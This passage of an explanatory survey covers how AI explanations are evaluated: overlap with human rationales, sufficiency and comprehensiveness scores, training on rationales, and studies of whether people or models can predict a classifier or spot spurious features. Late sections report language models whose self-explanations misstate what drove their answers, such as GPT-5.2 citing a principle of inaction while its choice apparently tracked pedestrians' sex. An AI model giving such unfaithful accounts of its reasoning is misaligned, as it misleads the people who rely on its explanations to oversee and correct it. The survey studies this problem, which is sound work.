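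DeYoung and colleagues score a model by how much its rationale overlaps with the human one. Suppose a film review ends with "the acting is superb and moving". A person marks "the acting is superb", and an explanation method reports that the model used "is superb and moving". Either phrase is a good reason to call the review positive, but they share only two of their six distinct words, so the intersection over union is 2/6, or 0.33. The benchmark counts a match only above 0.5, so this is a miss. Token F1, a more lenient score, combines precision (the share of the method's words that are also in the human rationale) with recall (the share of the person's words that the method found). Both are one half here, so token F1 is 0.5.

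People don't fully agree with each other on rationales either. When DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority, the average token F1 was 0.80 for both film reviews and e-SNLI, and 0.62 for the yes-or-no questions. A model that scored 0.6 on those questions would match the majority about as well as the average annotator does.

### Did the model use those words?

Overlap measures plausibility. For faithfulness, the benchmark has two other scores, which depend on how the model reacts when words are missing. One is sufficiency, the measure that Hase and colleagues used to study masking. With y for the model's answer to the full input x and r for the rationale alone, it is f(y | x) − f(y | r), and a low value is good. The other is

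comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x∖r),

where x∖r is the input without the rationale. Here a high value is good, because it means that confidence falls when the rationale is missing.

Suppose a model is 90 percent confident that the film review is positive. It is 85 percent confident given only "the acting is superb", and 80 percent confident given everything else. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The phrase is almost enough by itself, but the prediction hardly depends on it, probably because the rest of the review is positive too. The cow and the grass were redundant for Model A in the same way.

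Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of selecting a few words. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues average the two measures over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. They measure agreement with people by how consistently the words people marked rank above the others, where 1 is a perfect score.

They applied three such methods to the same network. Attention uses the weights with which the network combines information from different words. The gradient method is related to the one Feng and colleagues used for input reduction. The third, LIME, deletes words at random many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output. The last row for each dataset shows the results for random importance scores.

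| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| | Gradient | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| | LIME | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| | Random | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| | Gradient | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| | LIME | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
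| | Random | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

The film review network and its predictions are the same in all four rows. It seems to use much the same words as people when judged by attention, but when judged by LIME it agrees with people hardly more than random scores do, even though the words LIME picked had more influence on the network's output. The contrast was even greater on the yes-or-no questions, where agreement was 0.53 for attention and 0.07 for each of the other methods and for random scores. A high or low overlap score can therefore come from the explanation method as easily as from the model.

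*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for networks that process graphs such as molecules or citations, defines plausibility as how close a model's decision process, "as revealed by explanations", is to human rationales. This treats plausibility as a property of the model, which works only if the explanations reveal that process. Rathee and colleagues object to calling the overlap between explanations and human rationales "accuracy", since a model may not have learned the reasons that people would give.

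They also propose a way to check the explanation method first. They add false connections from items the network misclassified to training items with the right label, then retrain the network. If it now classifies an item correctly, it has probably used the false connections, so a good explanation should point to them. Without a check like this, it is hard to know whether disagreement with a human rationale reflects how the model works.

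### When people's reasons are not enough for a model

Researchers can avoid explanation methods altogether by giving a model only the words that people marked. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, did this with six datasets, four of them from ERASER. The others contain short excerpts from film reviews, known as SST, and comments by Wikipedia editors, some of which are personal attacks. They measured sufficiency on a reversed scale,

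S(r) = 1 − max(0, f(y | x) − f(y | r)),

so that 1 means the rationale preserves all of the model's confidence.

The human rationales were often not sufficient. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested, but on five of the six datasets the rationales were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or random forests, two much simpler methods. This is probably because RoBERTa interprets words in context, so removing the context affects it more. It is less likely that RoBERTa used worse evidence, since the simpler models made far more mistakes.

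Individual examples show several reasons for a low score. In one, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked evidence for the date but left out the album's title, which the model needed, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked those two words, which most people would recognize as a contradiction, but sufficiency was only 0.002. Carton and colleagues suggest that the model had not learned the rule people use. The model may also have failed because its input was two isolated words, the masking problem described earlier.

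An empty rationale can also get a nearly perfect sufficiency score. Annotators of the Wikipedia comments marked personal attacks, so a harmless comment such as "makes sense . have a good one ." has no marked words. The model had learned to predict "no attack" by default, even for a blank input, so the empty rationale preserved almost all of the model's confidence, with a sufficiency of 0.971.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the rationale with a blank input, written ∅:

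normalized sufficiency = (S(r) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅)).

Suppose a model is 98 percent sure that a comment is harmless, and 96 percent sure when given a blank input. The blank input then has a sufficiency of 1 − (0.98 − 0.96) = 0.98. Normalization reduces this to (0.98 − 0.98) / 0.02 = 0, so a rationale scores above 0 only if it adds information. On the real data, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than a blank input.

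Tests of human-model disagreement have the same weakness. Given a blank comment, a person would say it was impossible to tell, while this model would confidently predict "no attack". The model would only be giving its default prediction, which may well be sensible if attacks are rare, but the disagreement would look like a warning sign. Some of the confident predictions on short remnants could have the same cause. Researchers could check by also running the model on a blank input and counting only the confidence that the remnant adds.

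The opposite disagreement is also hard to interpret. The beer-rating network changed its ratings when it was given only the sentences people had marked. This may be because it had been using other parts of the reviews, because the marked sentences were incomplete, or because the text was shorter.

A fall in confidence doesn't always mean more mistakes. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, the human rationales had a sufficiency of 0.85, yet RoBERTa was more accurate with only the marked sentences than with the whole text. On SST, sufficiency was almost the same, but accuracy fell. The scores also vary with how long a model is trained. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but sufficiency and comprehensiveness kept changing considerably.

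Carton and colleagues also trained new RoBERTa models on the marked words alone. This made the models more accurate on rationale-only inputs for four of the six datasets, most clearly e-SNLI. They consider this a hopeful sign for training on human rationales. But the choice of words may reveal the label, as with the selected pixels. Annotators marked almost 40 percent of the words in entailment pairs and only 16 percent in neutral pairs, where they marked nothing in the premise. A model trained on the marked words could learn that a missing premise means "neutral" without understanding either sentence.

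Faithfulness scores are harder to interpret on out-of-domain data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on Yelp reviews and then tested it on SST. Its F1 score fell from 96.9 to 86.8. The normalized sufficiency of randomly chosen words rose from 0.23 to 0.41, and two standard explanation methods also scored 0.41 on SST. Without the random words for comparison, the explanations from those two methods would have seemed more faithful than before, when they were no better than random. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always including this comparison.

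They also tested models that first select part of the text and then classify the text from that part alone. On new data, these did about as well as models that used the full text. Whether relying on a small part of the input is harmful evidently depends on which part the model uses.

### Training models to use human reasons

If matching human rationales makes a model robust, then pushing a model toward them should improve its accuracy on new data. This is called explanation regularization. During training, the model minimizes

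L = L_task + λ Φ(m, h),

where L_task penalizes wrong labels, m contains the importance of each word according to an explanation method, and h contains a 1 for every word that people marked and a 0 for the rest. The function Φ measures how far apart m and h are. In one version it is the average absolute difference, (1/n) Σ |mₜ − hₜ|, over the n words. The weight λ sets how much the match counts.

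In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared 18 designs, pairing each of three explanation methods with each of six versions of Φ. They trained sentiment models on SST and tested them on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and long film reviews. They trained inference models on e-SNLI and tested them on MNLI. The table shows results for ordinary training and four of the designs, using accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference, averaged over three training runs.

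| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention, absolute difference | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Gradient, ranking only | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Learned explainer, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

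Joshi and colleagues report no significant gain on data like the training data, although most of the gradient designs scored almost three points higher on e-SNLI. The differences on new data are larger and include both gains and losses. The ranking design, which only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones, had the best result on MNLI but worsened every sentiment result on new data.

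The design in the second row of the table gives a fairer estimate of the method's effect than the best of the 18 designs, because Joshi and colleagues chose it for further sentiment experiments based on data like the training data. It gained 1.3 points on Amazon, 2.5 on Yelp and 5.7 on long film reviews. The 5.7-point gain is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the ERASER test set has only 200 film reviews and the accuracy of the ordinary models varied by almost seven points between runs.

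Another weakness of the inference result is that the ordinary model scored only 76.2 on e-SNLI, where other researchers' models reach about 90 and even a hypothesis-only model reaches about 70. Rationales may help mainly when a model has learned the task badly.

Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, which pair test examples with edited versions that have a different meaning, like the edited premises described earlier. A model passes only if it gets the original and all of its edited versions right. On film reviews, the pass rate rose from 73.9 to 81.5 percent with the second row's design. The ranking design gained nine points on MNLI, but its pass rate on inference was 16.2 percent, compared with 16.8 percent for ordinary training, so whatever improved on MNLI didn't help the model detect changes in meaning.

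### Is it the human reasons that help?

Explanation regularization also changes training in other ways, such as discouraging the model from spreading importance over many words, which could help regardless of which words people marked. The most direct control would be to train a model to match randomly chosen words, as many per sentence as people marked. The main comparisons in ER-TEST are with ordinary training, so they can't separate the effect of which words people chose from the effect of the extra training signal.

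The same paper contains two partial checks. In the first, Joshi and colleagues replaced the individual rationales with general lists of emotional words, treating every listed word as marked. With the second row's design, the lists gave 92.0 percent on Amazon, 94.1 on Yelp and 95.8 on long film reviews, almost the same as the individual rationales, so the models evidently didn't need anyone's judgment about particular sentences. But a list of words like "superb" and "awful" still reflects human knowledge of which words matter, so this check doesn't replace a test with random words. On artificial sentences that test specific skills, the lists did worse than individual rationales.

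The second check varied how many training examples had rationales. If human reasons cause the improvement, more of them should generally help more. When Joshi and colleagues chose the examples at random, accuracy on new data went up and down instead:

| Training examples with rationales | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| 5 percent | 91.6 | 93.4 | 92.4 |
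| 15 percent | 90.1 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| 50 percent | 90.3 | 91.9 | 89.8 |
| All | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |

With half of the rationales, the models did no better than with none. Some of this is surely noise, since each setting had only three runs. In another experiment, which started from 1,000 labeled examples, half an hour of marking rationales improved accuracy on new data about as much as a day of labeling more examples. The paper estimates that half an hour is enough to mark about 16 sentences. So few sentences are unlikely to have taught the model to rely on different evidence in general.

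### More agreement without more robustness

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) is especially useful here because it measured both agreement with human rationales and accuracy on new data for the same models. It trains two networks together, one that selects the most important words and one that classifies the text. Extra terms in the loss reward rationales for matching the human ones and for being sufficient and comprehensive. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained the system on e-SNLI with and without these terms, then tested it on MNLI and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words to predict that one sentence follows from the other.

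| Measure | Without the extra terms | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human rationales, e-SNLI (token F1) | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Sufficiency, MNLI (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Comprehensiveness, MNLI (higher is better) | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy, e-SNLI | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| Accuracy, MNLI | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| Accuracy, HANS | 67.1 | 66.1 |

The overlap tripled, to about the level of agreement between human annotators. The faithfulness scores improved too, so the new rationales do seem to reflect how the model makes its predictions. The gain in overlap also carried over to new data, rising from 0.20 to 0.62 on 50 MNLI examples that Ghasemi Madani and Minervini marked themselves. But accuracy on MNLI and HANS fell slightly. According to the paper's summary, the system is more accurate on new data. That may be true compared with earlier systems, but the human rationales don't appear to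 be the reason.

Even without the extra terms, these models scored almost 20 points higher on MNLI than the best of the 18 designs in ER-TEST. This fits the suspicion that rationales mostly help weak models, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

The overlap between the regularized system's rationales and the human ones was 0.80 when the system gave the right label and 0.70 when it gave the wrong one. Disagreement was a little greater for mistakes, as expected if disagreement is a warning sign, but someone who trusted every prediction with a human-looking rationale would accept many wrong ones.

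Part of the difficulty may be that the loss rewards the explanation directly. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) avoids this because a model could learn to "tweak the explainer", changing its explanations more than the basis for its predictions. The method never computes an explanation during training. It gives the model the human rationale as if it were a complete text, does the same with random words from the original text, and rewards the model for scoring the correct label higher on the rationale than on the random words.

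The random words serve as a contrast during training, so they don't show how a model trained on random rationales alone would perform. Resck and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, tweets and HateXplain, a collection of posts in which people marked the words that make a post hateful or offensive. The explanations became much more plausible, and accuracy fell little or not at all. The researchers had expected some loss, because a text reduced to its rationale looks different from the texts the model is later used on. Human-looking explanations therefore seem easy to obtain, which makes them weaker evidence that a model has changed in some more important way.

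### Finding shortcuts by comparing attention

Another approach uses the disagreement itself to find spurious words. Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, start from the idea that a shortcut word gets more attention from a model than from a human reader. For each word t and label y, they calculate

p(t, y) · log(p(y | t) / p(y)),

which is high if the word is common and tends to appear with that label. The probabilities come from attention instead of word counts, so a word counts for more if it gets more attention. They do this once with the model's attention and once with human attention, rescale both results, and call them I_model and I_human. The shortcut score is

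(I_model − I_human) / I_model.

If a word scored 0.8 for the model and 0.2 for people, its shortcut score would be 0.75.

Ren and Xiong simulated human attention with EZ-Reader, a program that estimates how long a reader's eyes rest on each word, because recording real eye movements is expensive. The program received the text but not the task, so its output can't show which words a person would use to decide whether two sentences contradict each other.

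To test the scores, Ren and Xiong masked the top 5 percent of suspicious words in the training data and retrained BERT. They tested it on HANS and on pairs of questions that share most of their words but differ in meaning.

| Words masked in training | HANS | Question pairs with different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 23.2 |
| Highest score from model attention | 64.5 | 37.8 |
| Highest score from simulated human attention | 64.0 | 37.2 |
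| Largest gap between the two | 65.1 | 40.7 |

The gap between the model's attention and human attention worked best, but the model's attention alone gave most of the improvement. Adding the comparison with human attention gained another 0.6 points on HANS and 2.9 on the question pairs.

Their complete method doesn't mask anything. It trains one copy of the model and uses its answers to teach a second copy, making those answers less certain for examples with many suspicious words. It also trains the second copy to match the simulated human attention. Together these steps raised BERT's accuracy to 70.1 percent on HANS, to 52.7 percent on the question pairs, and from 84.2 to 84.7 percent on ordinary MNLI examples.

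Ren and Xiong then removed one part of their method at a time. Accuracy on HANS was still 68.9 percent without the training to match human attention, but it was 66.3 percent when they scored suspicious words without the human comparison and 64.2 percent when they no longer made the first copy's answers less certain. The order was the same on the question pairs. Lowering the model's confidence on suspicious examples therefore contributed the most, and training it to match human attention the least. A known alternative that also lowers confidence on such examples, but uses no human attention, reached 69.1 percent on HANS.

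The list of suspicious words suggests why the human comparison added so little. For contradictions in MNLI, the word "no" scored 1.00 with the model's attention and 0.94 with simulated human attention. It came second on the final list even though the gap was only 6 percent. Ren and Xiong infer from the similar scores that words which matter to models also matter to people. But both scores use the same labels, and "no" often appears in contradictions, so the scores would be similar even if people decided in a completely different way.

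The first item on the list is the period, which no reader needs to recognize a contradiction. The third is "not", which even an ideal reader needs, as Joshi, Pan and He pointed out. Masking "not" during training stops the model from treating it as a sign of contradiction, but also stops the model from learning when it is one.

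## Can people use explanations to predict a model and find spurious features?

Comparing an explanation with the words people marked shows whether it looks reasonable to them. Another way to test an explanation is to measure simulatability, which is how well people who read it can predict the model's outputs. People can predict a model even when they think its reasons are bad. For example, someone who learns that a classifier relies on grass can predict that it will miss a cow on a beach. Simulatability experiments may therefore show whether people can detect a spurious feature when they have more to go on than minimal evidence that makes no sense to them.

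### Why the test needs a baseline

In forward simulation, an observer sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for an edited version of that input. Researchers can add an explanation to either test to measure how much it helps the observer.

To find out whether explanations help people predict a model, researchers must also measure how well people predict it without them, because people can make many correct predictions from the inputs alone. For example, if a model labels 90 percent of film reviews correctly, someone who reads the reviews and ignores the explanations could predict about 90 percent of its labels by assuming that the model is always right.

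In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first experiments to isolate this effect. They chose inputs so that the model was right on only half of them, which kept people from doing well by assuming the model was right. In the forward test, they explained one set of examples and tested people on another, because an explanation often reveals the output it explains. They also required a prediction for every input, so that a method couldn't do well by covering only a few easy cases.

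The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Over 39 test sessions, they made 2,166 predictions about networks that judged film reviews or used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions.

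Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives weights to a few words or fields. Anchor gives a condition under which the output is very likely. Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that eventually changes the output, and Prototype shows a similar training example. Composite combines all four. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the students' accuracy. The columns for reviews and records combine both tests, and the last two columns combine both kinds of data.

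| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Without explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7 percent of the outputs for reviews and 70.7 percent for income records. Only two of the gains from explanations were statistically significant, LIME's on income records and Prototype's on counterfactual tests. Both are uncertain because the margin of error was almost nine points either way, and among twenty comparisons about one would probably pass the usual threshold by chance. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) provides some support for LIME's advantage, since a trained program that took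 the forward test also did best with LIME, followed by Anchor and no explanation.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network gave its output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who gave an explanation a higher rating made better predictions, although their data can't rule out a modest link. An explanation that people rate highly, like one with a high plausibility score, may not help them understand the model.

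One film review shows what the explanations lacked. The network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its output for "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which it classified as negative. Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely, which doesn't help once that word is gone. After seeing explanations, the students got only 7 of 13 predictions for this review right. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will have to distinguish what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary.

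### When language models explain their own answers

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which might convey more than a list of weighted words. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can use such explanations to predict a model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation is a good explanation of the model, even though it is wrong about birds.

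GPT-4 failed a test of this kind. When Chen and colleagues asked "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", it answered yes, explaining that people in Morocco seldom eat pork for religious reasons and that a BLT contains bacon. This explanation is sensible, but it would lead a reader to expect the same answer about pork belly, which GPT-4 said was not hard to find there.

To measure this, Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions and asked people which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Let C* be the follow-up questions for which it implied an answer, h(x′) the answer a person inferred for question x′, and o(x′) the model's actual answer. Then

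precision = (number of questions in C* with h(x′) = o(x′)) / (number of questions in C*).

They also measured generality, defined as one minus the average similarity between the questions in C*. An explanation about what people eat applies to more varied questions than one about bacon in Casablanca, so it has higher generality. In the experiments, the two measures were almost unrelated.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision averaged 79.8 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the models wrote their reasoning before or after the answer. The correlation between precision and how convincing people found the explanations was only 0.01. Two people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.39, so disagreement among raters can't explain the near-zero correlation with precision.

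The 79.8 percent figure is hard to judge because there was no baseline. The models answered 75.9 percent of the original questions correctly. If the follow-up questions were about as hard, a person who knew the right answers and ignored the explanations would have predicted the models nearly as well.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured predictions with and without explanations. They tested 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on yes-or-no judgments from seven datasets. The models judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, an employee would quit or someone earned more than $50,000. One dataset contained moral dilemmas about a car that must hit one of two groups of people.

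Mayne and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, one pair per test. They took both cases from existing data where possible, with no more than two differences between them, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. A real second case is more likely to make sense than one produced by random edits. The model under test judged the first case and explained its answer. An observer saw the first case and the answer, then predicted the model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

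If accuracy is A₀ without the explanation and A₁ with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Normalized gain is the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest gain possible. Suppose an observer's accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79. It could have risen by at most 0.30, so the normalized gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, even though it adds only three correct predictions per hundred. A score of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative score means it made predictions worse.

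Mayne and colleagues used five language models, rather than people, as predictors and averaged their results. Explanations from all 18 models helped on average. The normalized gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent, and the ordinary gain from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain varied by subject, averaging 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas.

Some errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues sampled two of the models repeatedly to estimate the best score a perfect predictor could reach. The estimate was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B, compared with an actual score of 35.6 percent, and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9 percent. Randomness therefore does not explain most of the errors.

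An explanation might help either because it reveals something about the particular model or because it contains good general reasoning about the case. To separate the two, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, it was 35.9 percent with their own explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from other families.

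Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves, but another model's explanation provided about nine tenths of the gain. Much of the help may have come from ordinary reasoning about the cases, such as which symptoms suggest heart disease. If so, these explanations might help a lot with a model that reasons in the usual way and much less with one that relies on an odd cue. The use of real cases adds to this concern, because few pairs in the data will separate a spurious feature from the proper evidence if it nearly always accompanies that evidence.

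### Explanations that misled every predictor

Explanations that improve predictions on average can still mislead in some cases. Mayne and colleagues report how often an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer for ten of the models. The rate ranged from 5.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1 percent for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. It was 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2.

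In one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers on both sides were equal. A reader would expect it to continue straight again when the men and women changed places, but it swerved, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

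The two answers suggest that the sex of the pedestrians mattered, although the explanation mentioned only a principle about inaction. Each answer came from a single run, so some of the switch could be chance. Asking the same two questions many times would show whether the model consistently spared the women.

Hidden reliance on sex like this was not typical of the misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that changing a person's sex, race or age in the income task made almost no difference to how likely an explanation was to mislead. In the breast cancer task, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Changing the tumor's degree of malignancy had the largest effect on the models' answers but no clear effect on how likely an explanation was to mislead. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting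 complicated judgments into words and were not hiding social bias.

### Do people gain as much as models do?

The results for people are much weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested people and language models on follow-up questions to StrategyQA. They generated some of these questions with language models and others by rule, for example by replacing "all" with "some". Twenty-eight volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers before and after seeing its explanations, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

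| Kind of follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| An assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| Facts added | 76 | 82 |
| A key word replaced | 76 | 80 |
| "All", "some" or a similar word replaced | 82 | 84 |
| All questions | 61.4 | 63.4 |

With the explanations, the volunteers made about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the same questions twice, but they felt they understood the model much better than their predictions showed.

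One participant wrote that the model would surely call police officers' work dangerous, because its explanation had compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs. Hong and Roth use this explanation as an example of one that is persuasive but doesn't determine the model's next answer. In such cases, people sometimes abandoned a correct prediction. Explanations helped more when they contained a clear rule that applied to the follow-up question.

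Language models gained far more from the same kinds of explanations than people did. A weaker model judge improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge made the same prediction as a person only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with model predictors may therefore not reflect how much people would gain.

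The stronger judge improved less because it had fewer errors to correct. A strong observer can also lose accuracy by trusting an explanation too much. If an explanation points to the right prediction 70 percent of the time, an observer who always follows it will be right 70 percent of the time. This helps someone who would otherwise have been right 60 percent of the time but hurts someone who would have been right 80 percent of the time.

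Something like this may have happened in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026). The researchers had an AI agent look for surprising behavior in language models and edit the prompts to find its causes. They then used the agent's findings to train models to explain their own behavior. On new cases, these explanations helped weak simulators predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. As in Mayne and colleagues' study, the simulators were models, so we don't know whether people would resemble the weak or the strong ones.

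A better method was to train models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behavior. This training also improved their predictions on new kinds of prompts. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behavior just as well, so this experiment gave no sign of the special self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported, though the two tests differ and this one used small models.

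How much an explanation helps also depends on its form. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, had GPT-5 mini predict three smaller models' answers to questions about SQuAD passages. Naming the single word or phrase that had most influenced the smaller model's earlier answer changed prediction accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Naming the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points, and showing the smaller model's written reasoning added 18 to 24. Most of that last gain remained when a different model wrote the reasoning, so much of it again came from information about the passage.

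The same models were easy or hard to predict depending on whether the observer received a sentence or a word. If people can't predict a model from one influential word, such as a one-word remnant from input reduction, the reason may be that one word is a bad explanation, even if the model uses sensible evidence.

### Did people notice the snow?

In other experiments, people had to decide whether a model was relying on something it shouldn't, rather than predict its outputs. The best known is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

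Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures "wolf" or "husky". Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that had mattered most to the prediction.

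| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment can't show by how much. The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, and there was no control group, so some might have noticed the snow by looking at the pictures again. Almost half of them had already thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The ten pictures also included the two model mistakes most likely to reveal the problem.

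The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later version of the husky and wolf task that did have a control group. People in that group saw a map of visually striking areas that did not depend on the classifier. All the explanation methods tested gave better results than this map, so the benefit didn't come only from people trying harder when they have something extra to look at.

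The LIME paper also includes an experiment with an ordinary dataset, in which two classifiers sorted messages from online discussion groups by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One was trained on the original messages, which contained telltale details such as authors' names, and the other on a version with many of these details removed. The first was more accurate on messages from the same source (94.0 versus 88.6 percent) but less accurate on religious and atheist websites (57.3 versus 69.0 percent).

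Crowd workers with no experience in machine learning saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side and were good at choosing which classifier would do better in the real world. In another experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Its accuracy on the websites improved over three rounds of this. People can evidently recognize some spurious features when an explanation shows them. But an author's name is an easy one to recognize, because it is readable and has no obvious connection to religion.

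### What if people don't know what to look for?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training pictures for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. In one dataset, the tag appeared on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

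To confirm that a model relied on a signal, they added it to new pictures. If j is the class that goes with the signal, f(x) the model's answer to picture x, and x + c the same picture with the signal added, then

spurious score = P(f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j).

This score is the probability that adding the signal changes the model's answer from another class to j. A model that labeled an X-ray "adolescent" without the tag and "before puberty" with it would be relying on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for every signal and class were below 0.1.

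Explanation maps, which highlight influential pixels, highlighted the tag in tagged pictures for models that relied on it, but also for models that did not. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For photographs of dogs, the four mapping methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for models that relied on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for models that did not. A tester who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the model relied on it.

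The maps were little use for the blur, which has no clear shape to highlight. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture, so a tester who has never thought of tags may not look at the pictures that would reveal the problem.

In the final experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told only some participants about possible spurious signals. SmoothGrad is one of the mapping methods. TCAV measures how much an output depends on concepts chosen in advance, and influence functions list the training pictures that most affected an output. The table gives the median ratings.

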